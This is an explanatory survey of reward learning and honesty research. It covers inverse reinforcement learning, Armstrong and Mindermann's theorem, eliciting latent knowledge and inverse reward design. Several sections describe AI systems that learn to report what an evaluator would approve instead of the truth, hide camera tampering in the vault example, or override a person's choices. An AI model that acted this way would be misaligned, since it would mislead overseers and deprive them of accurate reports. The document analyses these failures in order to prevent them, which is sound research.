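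*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on proofs that as few as two environments can be enough to infer a transferable reward if they differ suitably in where actions lead. Swapping the rooms of a house makes such a difference, unlike repainting the kitchen. The paper's learner first watches the expert in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The paper proves that after the initial phase, the learner's loss in the worst available environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available.

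In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The version with the initial phase caught up after about 60. When the learner chose its own mazes, it often picked ones where the expert could not reach any goal. In open mazes of this kind, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the ordinary squares were worth the same.

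The guarantee has limits. If a new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, some error can remain however many demonstrations the learner sees. The method also assumes that the expert follows a Boltzmann-like rule with a known amount of noise, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the expert does worse than the rule implies, the bound on the learner's loss grows in proportion.

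### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The results so far assume that the learner knows how reward leads to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the learner has to infer this as well. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is the person's reward function and *p* is a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they assume it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

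An agent's behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Inferring the wrong reward can also lead a machine to perform badly. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it gets than the best policy would. For any policy a machine adopts without knowing the reward, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

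Researchers usually escape from results like this by preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then give three degenerate pairs that fit any policy perfectly:

- an indifferent planner, which produces π whatever the reward, paired with a reward of zero everywhere;
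- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

The three degenerate pairs are simple because each can be built from the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour. A short program can apply that planner to that reward to get the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for example, only needs a check of whether a given action is the one the policy picks. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest possible explanation by at most a small constant.

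A similar argument applies if we reverse both signs in a sensible explanation. If (*p*, *R*) fits the behaviour, so does (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* treats every reward the way *p* would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel, and adding them takes very little code. A learner therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how much of each person's offer was bias and explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, Occam's razor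 favours the wrong explanations. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program, so an explanation 20 bits longer starts with about a millionth of the weight. Observation can't make up the difference, because all the explanations fit the behaviour equally well.

### The woman who eats cake

Suppose a woman eats cake every day and says that she wants to stop. At least five explanations fit everything she does and says:

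| Planner | What she wants | What a machine serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | Anything at all |
| Greedy | To eat cake every day and to say that she wants to stop | Bring cake and listen to her complain |
| Anti-greedy | To do anything except what she does | Take away the cake and silence her |
| Sensible, but gives in to temptation | Health more than cake | Help her keep cake out of the house |
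| The reverse of the sensible planner | To damage her health | Make her ill |

All five predict that she will eat cake tomorrow. If she then pays a friend to lock the cake away, the greedy and indifferent explanations can still account for it, even though it looks like strong evidence for the fourth. The greedy explanation can include a reward for paying the friend, and the indifferent one treats the payment as another thing she does. The observer in the theorem already knows what she would do in every such situation, so it would learn nothing new from further observations. This differs from the house with two doors, where the learner knew how the woman made choices and could identify her reward by changing the environment.

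To choose the fourth explanation, a learner needs a *normative assumption*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for a premise about the reward or the planner that cannot come from observation alone. For example, it could assume that people's calm statements about their long-term goals are a better guide to what they want than their behaviour in front of a cake. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows purely from facts about what is.

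### How far the theorem reaches

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol "0" and every other explanation is very long. Their proof therefore requires a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which short programs can express the steps for building the degenerate pairs, as they can in ordinary programming languages.

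A language with terms such as "temptation" built in might make the sensible explanation short, which would refute the conjecture. The theorem would still hold, because a few lines of code would still turn the sensible explanation into a degenerate one. The two explanations would then be nearly the same length, so a modest further preference for sensible explanations could decide between them. A system trained on human writing may well start with a prior of this kind, in which case the normative assumption came from the people who wrote the text.

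Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains if the measure also counts running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but still allow mixtures that use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others.

The theorem compares only the lengths of explanations and ignores how a person's mind works. Knowledge of psychology might therefore help, and Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only four tens would beat. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice decides to call. She may want his money and have judged from the odds that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he does. In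 this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she relied on the odds or on Bob's manner.

The inspector would still have to know which process in her brain represents winning and which represents Bob. For someone eating cake, the inspector would also have to decide which process counts as wanting and which as temptation. Brain scans can inform this decision, but they can't supply the rule for making it. Once someone has supplied a rule, psychology narrows the choice a great deal.

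Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely work out one another's goals and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, they conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. The practical problem then looks much more manageable, because a machine could adopt these assumptions. But people don't always agree. The paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study in which people disagreed about which choice in a puzzle was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

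The machine could ask the woman what she wants, but she already says that she wants to stop, and all five explanations account for her saying so. What she says is evidence about her goals only if the machine assumes that she is usually sincere and knows her own mind. This assumption is small and plausible, and it eliminates all the degenerate explanations in the table. It is less useful for learning the details of her goals, since even the order of questions can change what people say about their values. Learning from a written reward function requires a similar assumption about its author, and inverse reward design starts from that assumption.

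The theorem therefore puts a strong limit on what observation alone can reveal, but it is a weak argument against systems that start with human assumptions. Finding the right reward also wouldn't settle how a machine should treat an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a machine that simply maximised such a person's reward would gain by overriding the person's choices. It could, for example, take control of the cake eater's diet whether or not she agreed.

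### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers usually write down a model of human behaviour and accept that it is imperfect. In his introduction to Steinhardt's essay *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Rohin Shah suggests that a hand-built model of human biases, though incomplete, would do better than assuming that people are optimal. Researchers could improve the model as they noticed its failures. How well this works depends on how much harm a small error in the model does.

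Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways such errors can mislead a learner. The learner may be wrong about what the person could do, like the robot that did not know the filing cabinet was locked, or about what the person knew. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting might infer that they enjoy resetting it.

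They also simulated a woman, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. Doing the work reduces her reward by 1 unit. One learner modelled her as rational apart from random noise. After she had put off the task for six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less than 1 to her. When she did the work on the last day, its estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed all her behaviour to noise. A second learner, which allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

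A model can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about their goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the real goal but gets two days wrong for other reasons scores 98, so choosing between them by predictive accuracy alone would favour the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to reply that finer details, such as how the person works, might reveal the goal, but they note that more realistic models have sometimes predicted worse than crude ones.

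Skalse and Abate prove general results about errors of this kind. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies the same way. For Boltzmann rationality and any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, they show that even a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to an inferred reward almost as far as possible from the true one. This happens because very different rewards can produce nearly the same behaviour.

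For example, suppose the woman in the hall prefers the study by only 0.01. With β at 1, she goes to the study 50.25% of the time. If she preferred the kitchen by the same amount, she would go to the study 49.75% of the time. A learner would need about 160,000 observations to be reasonably sure which room she preferred. The difference hardly matters to her, but a robot that maximises the inferred reward would always take her to the room with the higher inferred reward.

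Assuming the wrong discount factor, γ, can also make the inferred reward wrong. If the kitchen has a potential of 1,000 and the rest of the study reward stays the same, going through the right door now gives a reward of 500, and each step in the kitchen gives a penalty of 500. With γ at 0.5, the later penalties add up to exactly 500, so the kitchen is still worth 0 in total and the woman's behaviour doesn't change. With γ at 0.49, the penalties add up to only about 480. The kitchen is then worth about 19.6 and the study about 0.96, so a person with this reward would almost always choose the kitchen. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward will be close to the true one. The same is true of any error about where actions lead. An error in β doesn't remove the guarantee, because it changes only the scale of the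 inferred reward.

These theorems concern the worst case. The reward in the kitchen example fits the behaviour, but few people would think of it, and a learner that excluded rewards with such large cancelling amounts would avoid this mistake. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards in a similar way, but add that this isn't straightforward, because the true reward must remain among those the learner considers.

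### People who are still learning, or never do well

A person's behaviour may also change while the machine is watching. Someone new to films might try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove results about two kinds of learner. One is a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can work out what such a learner likes best by copying their latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of their preferences, because a viewer who ends up watching only thrillers may never reveal how much they like comedies.

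The other kind of learner gradually settles into Boltzmann choice, so it keeps choosing less favoured options some of the time, which reveals much more. Suppose a viewer ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With β at 1, thrillers are worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln 3, or about 1.10, more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that counting choices in this way recovers the reward once its total is fixed, even though the viewer's early choices were misguided. The viewer's mistakes are informative because the observer knows what pattern they follow, and an observer who assumed the wrong pattern would misread them.

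Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume less about the pattern of mistakes. They consider several people who demonstrate the same task imperfectly, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best possible performance. The learner rules out every reward under which any person's shortfall would exceed their limit. Adding people can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. If the demonstrators are varied enough in the right ways, the best policy is optimal or nearly optimal under every remaining reward, even if none of the demonstrators came close to that policy. In some of these situations, two standard methods that look for a single best-fitting reward keep a fixed amount of error.

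The stated limits act as a normative assumption, because somebody has to judge how far each demonstrator falls short before anyone knows exactly what the goal is. A limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward. Even correct limits leave some useless rewards in the set. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every demonstrator optimal, so no demonstration can exclude it. Kim and colleagues have to add further criteria to stop their method from choosing it.

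## What can be proved about training on correct feedback

People can ask a machine questions and mark its answers right or wrong, instead of leaving it to infer their goals from what they do. If every mark is correct, the machine may learn to give true answers or to give the answers its marker would approve. These are the same answers as long as the marker makes no mistakes.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI operates the defences of a vault that holds a diamond. It predicts what the security camera will show under each possible plan, and people choose a plan whose predicted video looks good. But a video can also look good because the plan swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the AI has to represent the trick somewhere, so people would like to ask it whether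 the diamond is still there.

Developers could train an AI to answer questions about break-ins by using simple ones that anyone can follow on video. Two kinds of system would get all of these questions right. A *direct translator* describes what happened according to the AI's own model of events. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If people ever mark a true answer wrong, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistake.

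### A diagram of the problem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into theorems. They use *causal influence diagrams*, drawings of a decision and everything that bears on it. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions, and diamonds for *utility*, the score that training maximises. An arrow from rain to wet streets means that rain helps make streets wet. An arrow into a decision shows what information the decision-maker has.

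One of their examples is a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct, with an engineer grading its answers. The diagram has four main parts:

- *Y*, a circle, is whether the code is correct;
- *D*, a square, is the system's answer;
- *E*, a circle, is the engineer's own verdict on the code;
- *U*, a diamond, is the reward, which is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 if it doesn't.

Arrows run from *D* and *E* to *U*, but not from *Y* to *U*, so the truth about the code can affect the reward only through the engineer's verdict. In training, the engineer can tell whether each piece of code is correct, so *E* always equals *Y*. Later the system handles code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The engineer then cannot observe *Y* directly, so *Y* is *latent* for the engineer and *E* is only a best guess.

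Suppose there are 1,000 pieces of training code and then 100 new ones, and the engineer misses the faults in 40 of the new ones. A system that can find every fault might follow either of two policies:

| Policy | Training answers that match the engineer | New answers that match the engineer | New answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report whether the code is correct | 1,000 | 60 | 100 |
| Report what the engineer would say | 1,000 | 100 | 60 |

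Friedl and colleagues call a system that follows the policy in the bottom row an *evaluation simulator*, because the evaluator doesn't have to be a person.

Developers want an honest system. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, and a truthful answer as one that is true. A football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy will sometimes be honest but wrong. Developers usually can't reward honesty directly, because they can't read a system's beliefs. But if they reward true answers, a system does best by giving its best guess, so correct feedback also rewards honesty during training. The theorems are about how the system behaves after training.

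### Two goals, one training record

Friedl and colleagues start with a general result about goals. Let *S* be the set of conditions available in training, *U* the training reward and *Ũ* some other reward. The environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between *U* and *Ũ* if, under every condition in *S*, exactly the same policies are best for both. *Ũ* *substantially diverges* from *U* if, under some condition in training or outside it, every policy that is best for *Ũ* scores very badly on *U*.

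Their Lemma 1 assumes that training might produce any system that does as well as possible on *U* under all the conditions in *S*. It states that if the environment is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *Ũ*, training might produce a system that competently pursues *Ũ* in new conditions, which is goal misgeneralisation.

The proof considers a system that does what is best for *Ũ* everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this system also does what is best for *U* throughout training, so training might produce it. Because the rewards diverge, it performs very badly as measured by *U* under some new condition. The same argument would apply to the simulated mice if the cheese were in the corner of every training maze.

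Theorem 5.1 applies this way of thinking to an evaluator who makes mistakes during training. A mistake is *learnable* if, for some question in training,

the most likely verdict *E*, given what the system sees ≠ the most likely truth *Y*, given what the system sees

If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every system that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator.

For example, suppose the engineer approves 80% of programs with a certain kind of fault, and the system can recognise the fault but can't tell which of these programs the engineer will approve. Answering "incorrect" earns an average of 0.2 on such programs, and answering "correct" earns 0.8. A system that maximises its reward has to answer "correct" even though it recognises the fault. If the engineer approved only 30% of these programs, "incorrect" would earn 0.7, so the honest answer would still maximise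 reward. As with the desk photographs, occasional random errors do little harm compared with systematic ones. Human raters who regularly prefer a convincing wrong answer to an awkward right one would be making mistakes that a system could learn.

The proof of Theorem 5.1 covers only the system's training conditions. The system could copy the engineer's verdict on this one kind of fault and be honest about all other code, including code it has never seen. The theorem rules out complete honesty, but it doesn't show how much other code the system will be dishonest about.

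Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result, assumes that the evaluator never makes a mistake in training but would make some under at least one other condition. It also assumes that the training is *indifferent* between systems that do equally well, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

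This follows from Lemma 1. Let *U* be a reward of 1 for giving the most likely true answer, and let *Ũ* be a reward of 1 for matching the evaluator. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same policies are best for both rewards. Under the new condition, the two rewards no longer have the same best policies, so indifferent training may produce a system that pursues *Ũ*.

"Impossibility" here means that such training cannot guarantee honesty. It might still produce an honest system, but the theorem does not establish how likely this is. The result is weaker than Theorem 5.1, under which no system that earns the highest reward can be fully honest. Removing all the learnable mistakes from the feedback therefore makes it possible for a system to earn the highest reward and be fully honest.

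### Knowing how the world works

A theorem seems to support the hope that a more capable system would learn the truth rather than the engineer's view of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any system that continues to do well through a large enough range of changes must have learned the causal structure of its world.

Suppose correct programs usually pass their tests and faulty ones usually fail. A system could judge programs well by reading the test log and ignoring the code. If someone then edits the log so that every test appears to have passed, the faulty programs are still faulty. To keep judging them well, a system has to take into account that the code affects the log and that changing the log doesn't repair the code. Records of programs and their logs wouldn't be enough to establish this, because the two would be correlated whichever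 one caused the other.

The proof recovers the system's causal model from the points at which its decisions change. For example, a system might have to label a program "correct" or "incorrect" without reading it, and earn 1 if the label is right. Experimenters tell it that, with probability *p*, they will replace the program with a faulty one. If a share *q* of ordinary programs is correct, "correct" is the better label when (1 − *p*)*q* is greater than 0.5. If the system switches to "incorrect" when *p* reaches 0.375, it is acting as if *q* is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these switching points, under changes to all the variables that influence the utility, reveal how each of those variables depends on the others, including variables the system never observes directly.

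A system that falls slightly short of the best possible score still reveals an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may lack some weak causal links. For the theorem to apply, the system must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, its decision must not affect the environment, and the best decision must depend on what the environment is like. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for systems that do well only on average, choose partly at random, or see only part of their surroundings. What a system has to learn depends on its tasks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a system that only has to do well at its next step may not need to learn anything about how its environment changes.

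These results concern what a system must know, and Richens and Everitt take its utility as given. They also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for *any* utility that depends on the variables in the model. In the code example, the engineer is part of the world being modeled. A system that has learned how code goes wrong and how the engineer reaches a verdict can work out both the true answer and the answer the engineer would give, and it can use that knowledge equally well to aim for either one.

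Greater capability can make the problem worse. A system that couldn't predict the engineer's mistakes could do no better than report the truth as well as it could. Theorem 5.1 applies once the system has enough information to distinguish the likely truth from the engineer's likely verdict.

### Predicting a system from its behaviour

If training leaves the goal open, developers might watch the finished system and try to predict what it will do in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far this can work. They assume favourable conditions, in which the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise and the system is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was trained. The observer doesn't know which causal model the system uses to predict what would happen elsewhere.

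In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Out of every 100 patients, 40 have a certain level of blood pressure. All 40 get better on treatment A, and 20 of them get better on treatment B. The hospital now wants to use the AI for people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen how the other 60 would respond at that level, so the AI might believe that treatment A would help any number from 40 to 100 of the 100 patients, and that treatment B would help any number from 20 to 80.

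In the AI's view, then, treatment A could produce up to 40 fewer recoveries than B per 100 patients, or up to 80 more. Both extremes are consistent with everything the AI has done so far, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose. More familiar conditions would make prediction easier. If 90 of the 100 patients already had the right blood pressure, and 85 of those got better on A and 20 on B, the AI would have to expect at least 85 recoveries on A and at most 30 on B, so it would choose A.

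Watching the AI in more environments can also narrow the range, as watching the woman in the rebuilt house did. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, without learning how, the observer can't use its past behaviour to rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues also consider a system with a proxy goal. Suppose the AI maximises its own measure of health instead of the test result its developers recorded, and that when the test shows a patient is healthy, the AI's measure agrees at least 90% of the time. As far as the observer can tell, A could now be worse than B by as much as 64 patients in every 100, instead of 40. If the observer can assume nothing about how the two measures are related, the AI's behaviour gives no information about what it will choose.

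Perfect agreement between the measures in training would restore the original range but not narrow it, because the other 60 patients would still be unknown. Similarly, the code checker's answers match both the truth and the engineer's verdict on every piece of training code, but this doesn't establish how it will judge code with a fault the engineer would miss.

### Does training really have no preference?

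Theorem 5.2 relies heavily on the assumption of indifference, but real training methods favour some goals over others. As with the desks, when examples fit both goals, the learner's prior determines which one it learns. If training favoured honest systems over evaluation simulators by 1,000 to 1, the ambiguity would rarely matter, but perfect feedback would rarely help if those odds were reversed. Experiments, unlike the theorem, can measure which goal a given kind of training tends to select.

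Christiano and colleagues discuss whether a preference for simplicity would favor a human simulator or a direct translator. A human simulator needs a complete model of how a person reasons about the world. A direct translator only needs a way to find the relevant concepts, such as the diamond, in what the AI already represents, so it might well be simpler. But the translation could become very long if the AI represents the world in an unfamiliar way, for instance as an enormous number of particles. The human simulator doesn't get longer as the AI grows, so beyond some point it would be simpler.

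*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a language model's prior can help. In experiments by Collin Burns and colleagues, strong models trained on weaker models' answers corrected some of the weaker models' errors. If a strong model already has the concept that a weak one applies badly, the correct rule may be the simplest way to fit most of the answers. The strong models still reproduced some errors, and Harris and colleagues suggest that systematic errors are more likely to survive, because a simple rule such as "agree with the user" can account for many of them at once. This is what one would expect from Theorem 5.1.

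### Changing the feedback

Developers can also try to remove the ambiguity, as Harris and colleagues did by telling a small language model about its evaluator. The model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward for rejecting a wrong answer was always 1. The reward for accepting one was between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, which each prompt described. Flattery was therefore rewarded more than honesty only when the reward for accepting a wrong answer was above 1.

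The researchers then told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, which had never been the case in training. The model judged 73.8% of the answers correctly, while a model trained on the same rewards without the descriptions got 51.5% right. The 73.8% is an average over nine training runs, and the method worked in six of them and failed in three. The task was also very easy to check. The prompts described the evaluator's weakness accurately, which developers couldn't do if they didn't know where their own judgement fails.

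Another approach is to use an evaluator who knows more. *Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to teach a model to reveal what it knows through a second, honest persona. If an outside reviewer could have written the training examples after seeing only the model's answers, the model would most easily learn to imitate that reviewer. The examples therefore come from another model that has also seen the hidden instructions behind each answer, and so knows whether those instructions called for bias.

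Christiano and colleagues consider a version of this for the vault, in which a person tampers with the camera and then labels the video. A system that simulates an ordinary viewer would now make mistakes in training, but one that simulates an ideal viewer, who checks for every trick people could think of, would not. The second system would still fail to report a trick based on physics that nobody understands. Better evaluators reduce the number of situations in which the truth and the verdict differ, and this may be enough in practice. The guarantee that Theorem 5.2 rules out would require an evaluator who is right in every situation, or training that favours honesty for some other reason.

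### Looking inside the system

Training could favour honesty by using more than a system's answers. Two systems that give the same answers may arrive at them differently, and a method that rewards one kind of computation over another can distinguish between them. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out such methods, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work.

In the vault example, the AI may infer that a robber has taken the diamond long before it predicts the rest of the video. A direct translator could answer at that point, while a human simulator would normally have to wait for the video. Developers might therefore reward systems that use only the early stages of the AI's computation. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample in which a careful robber fixes the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. The AI would be able to predict what people will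 believe before it can predict whether the robber will go through with the theft, so the human simulator could answer first.

They also found counterexamples to their other proposals, although some were much less realistic than this one. They were looking for a method that would work no matter how the AI thinks, and Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%. A method that fails this very demanding standard could still work on the systems people build.

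The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal for detecting a human simulator. Such a system has to reproduce a person's reasoning, so its internal activity should help predict what people will believe. Developers could train a separate model to make those predictions from that activity, and penalise the system if they were accurate. But an honest system also has to know a good deal about how people think, if only to understand their questions. The test would have to distinguish a system that uses this knowledge to interpret the question from one that uses it to choose the answer.

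## Inverse reward design: treating a stated goal as evidence

Engineers usually write a reward function with certain situations in mind and check that it works in those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so her reward covers only those. The robot comes across lava, which her reward doesn't penalise. If the robot takes the reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

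"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the environments she was thinking of. *Inverse reward design* (IRD) means inferring the true reward from a proxy reward and the environment the designer wrote it for. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from a person's behaviour.

People interpret one another's words in a similar way. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Linguists call this *pragmatic* interpretation. In some models of it, the speaker picks words that a literal-minded listener would understand correctly, and the actual listener works out what such a speaker must have meant. In IRD, Alice is the speaker, and she picks a reward that would make a literal-minded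 robot behave well in her environments. The actual robot then works out what she must have wanted.

The comparison also helps explain when an omission is informative. "Some" suggests "not all" because "all" would have meant something different. The robot can't infer how Alice feels about lava from her not mentioning it, because a penalty for lava would have made no difference on maps without any. If her maps had contained lava and she had still left out the penalty, the robot could reasonably have concluded that she didn't mind it.

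### From the written reward to the intended one

The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it makes the robot behave well in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. Let *V*(*w*, *p*) be the total reward, under a candidate true reward *w*, of what the robot does in training when it maximises proxy *p*. The probability that Alice writes *p* is then

P(*p* given *w*) = e^(β*V*(*w*,*p*)) ÷ *Z*(*w*)

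Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. *Z*(*w*) is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the sum of e^(β*V*(*w*,*q*)) over every proxy *q* she could have written. Bayes' rule inverts the formula:

P(*w* given *p*) is proportional to P(*w*) × e^(β*V*(*w*,*p*)) ÷ *Z*(*w*)

where P(*w*) is the robot's prior.

For example, suppose β is 1 and a training map has two routes to the target, one of 3 steps across a cell of grass and one of 5 steps along dirt, with a reward of −1 per step. Alice can write a proxy that sends the robot across the grass or one that sends it around, and she writes the second. If grass carries no penalty, the routes are worth −3 and −5, so the probability of her writing that proxy is e^−5/(e^−3 + e^−5), or about 0.12. If crossing the grass carries a penalty of 4, the routes are worth −7 and −5, and the probability is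 about 0.88. Her choice therefore multiplies the odds that the penalty is 4 rather than 0 by e², or about 7.4.

The route she chose is worth −5 in both cases, because it doesn't touch the grass. All the evidence therefore comes from *Z*, which depends on how well the other proxy would have done.

In realistic cases *Z* is hard to compute, because Alice could have written infinitely many proxies and the robot would have to solve a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample, and it worked better when they added the candidate reward to the sample. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the routes the robot could take, as a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning does. The robot then reasons as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produces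 in training. The better it thinks Alice is at designing rewards, the larger β is.

### The lava that Alice forgot

Suppose the robot considers two candidates for the true reward that differ only in their weight on lava, which is 0 in one and −10 in the other. The training maps had no lava, so the behaviour produced by any proxy Alice could have written earns the same total under both. *V* and *Z* are therefore the same for both candidates, and the probabilities after seeing her reward equal the prior. This is true even if she wrote a 0 for lava, because a −10 would have produced the same behaviour on her maps.

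Suppose the prior probability of the −10 weight is 10%. On a new map, the robot can reach the target in 4 steps by crossing one lava cell, or in 6 by going around it. Each step again has a reward of −1.

| How the robot plans | Value of crossing | Value of the detour | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the written reward literally | −4 | −6 | Crosses |
| Maximises expected reward | −5 | −6 | Crosses |
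| Maximises reward in the worst case | −14 | −6 | Takes the detour |

Uncertainty about lava is therefore not enough to keep the robot out of it. Maximising expected reward is the same as using a single average reward, which here has a lava weight of −1. The robot would take the detour only if the bad weight had a probability above 20% or were much worse. With a weight of −1,000, a probability of 1% would be enough.

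Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use *risk-averse planning*. The robot draws a sample of candidate rewards, with more likely ones appearing more often. It judges each route by the sampled reward that gives it the lowest value, then picks the route for which that value is highest. With 20 draws in the lava example, there is a 12% chance that none has the bad weight, in which case the robot crosses. With 50 draws, the chance is about 0.5%.

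The robot can pick the worst reward once for the whole route or separately at each step. Picking it at each step is more cautious, and "Inverse Reward Design" found it substantially more reliable in tests. The paper suggests that the limited sample may be the reason. Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar terrains, each with an independent 10% chance of being dangerous in any one draw. With 50 draws, there is a 99% chance that each terrain is dangerous in at least one draw, but only about a 40% chance that both are dangerous in the same draw.

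Worst-case planning also depends on where the zero point is. If the numbers that describe an action are all zero, the action scores 0 under every candidate reward, and the robot will choose it unless an alternative scores above 0 under all of them. Putting the zero point at the starting position makes the robot stay there when it is very uncertain. In preliminary tests, the robot did best with the zero point at the average of what it would have encountered in training, a choice that draws it towards familiar routes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this worked because the test maps were similar to the training maps, and they expect the best choice to vary.

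### The Lavaland experiments

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The paper measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In the simplest test, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, and Alice's proxy gave lava an arbitrary weight. Another test used two sensors that always agreed in training about whether a cell was grass, dirt or target. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as target and the other as grass. A robot that took a proxy based on the first sensor literally would head into the lava. The IRD robot infers that a proxy based on the other sensor would have worked equally well in training, so it heads for a cell that both sensors register as target. In both tests, the IRD robot entered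 lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally.

These robots had indicators for everything that mattered, which real robots usually lack. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended scores were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and nobody had thought about lava. The researchers turned these scores into a proxy in two ways, one of which was to fit a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to 1,000 examples of the known terrains. With this proxy, the results were much like those of the simpler tests, and the IRD robot avoided lava even without an indicator for it. Rewards that penalised lava's unfamiliar numbers fitted the training behaviour as well as the proxy did, so a cautious planner kept away from lava.

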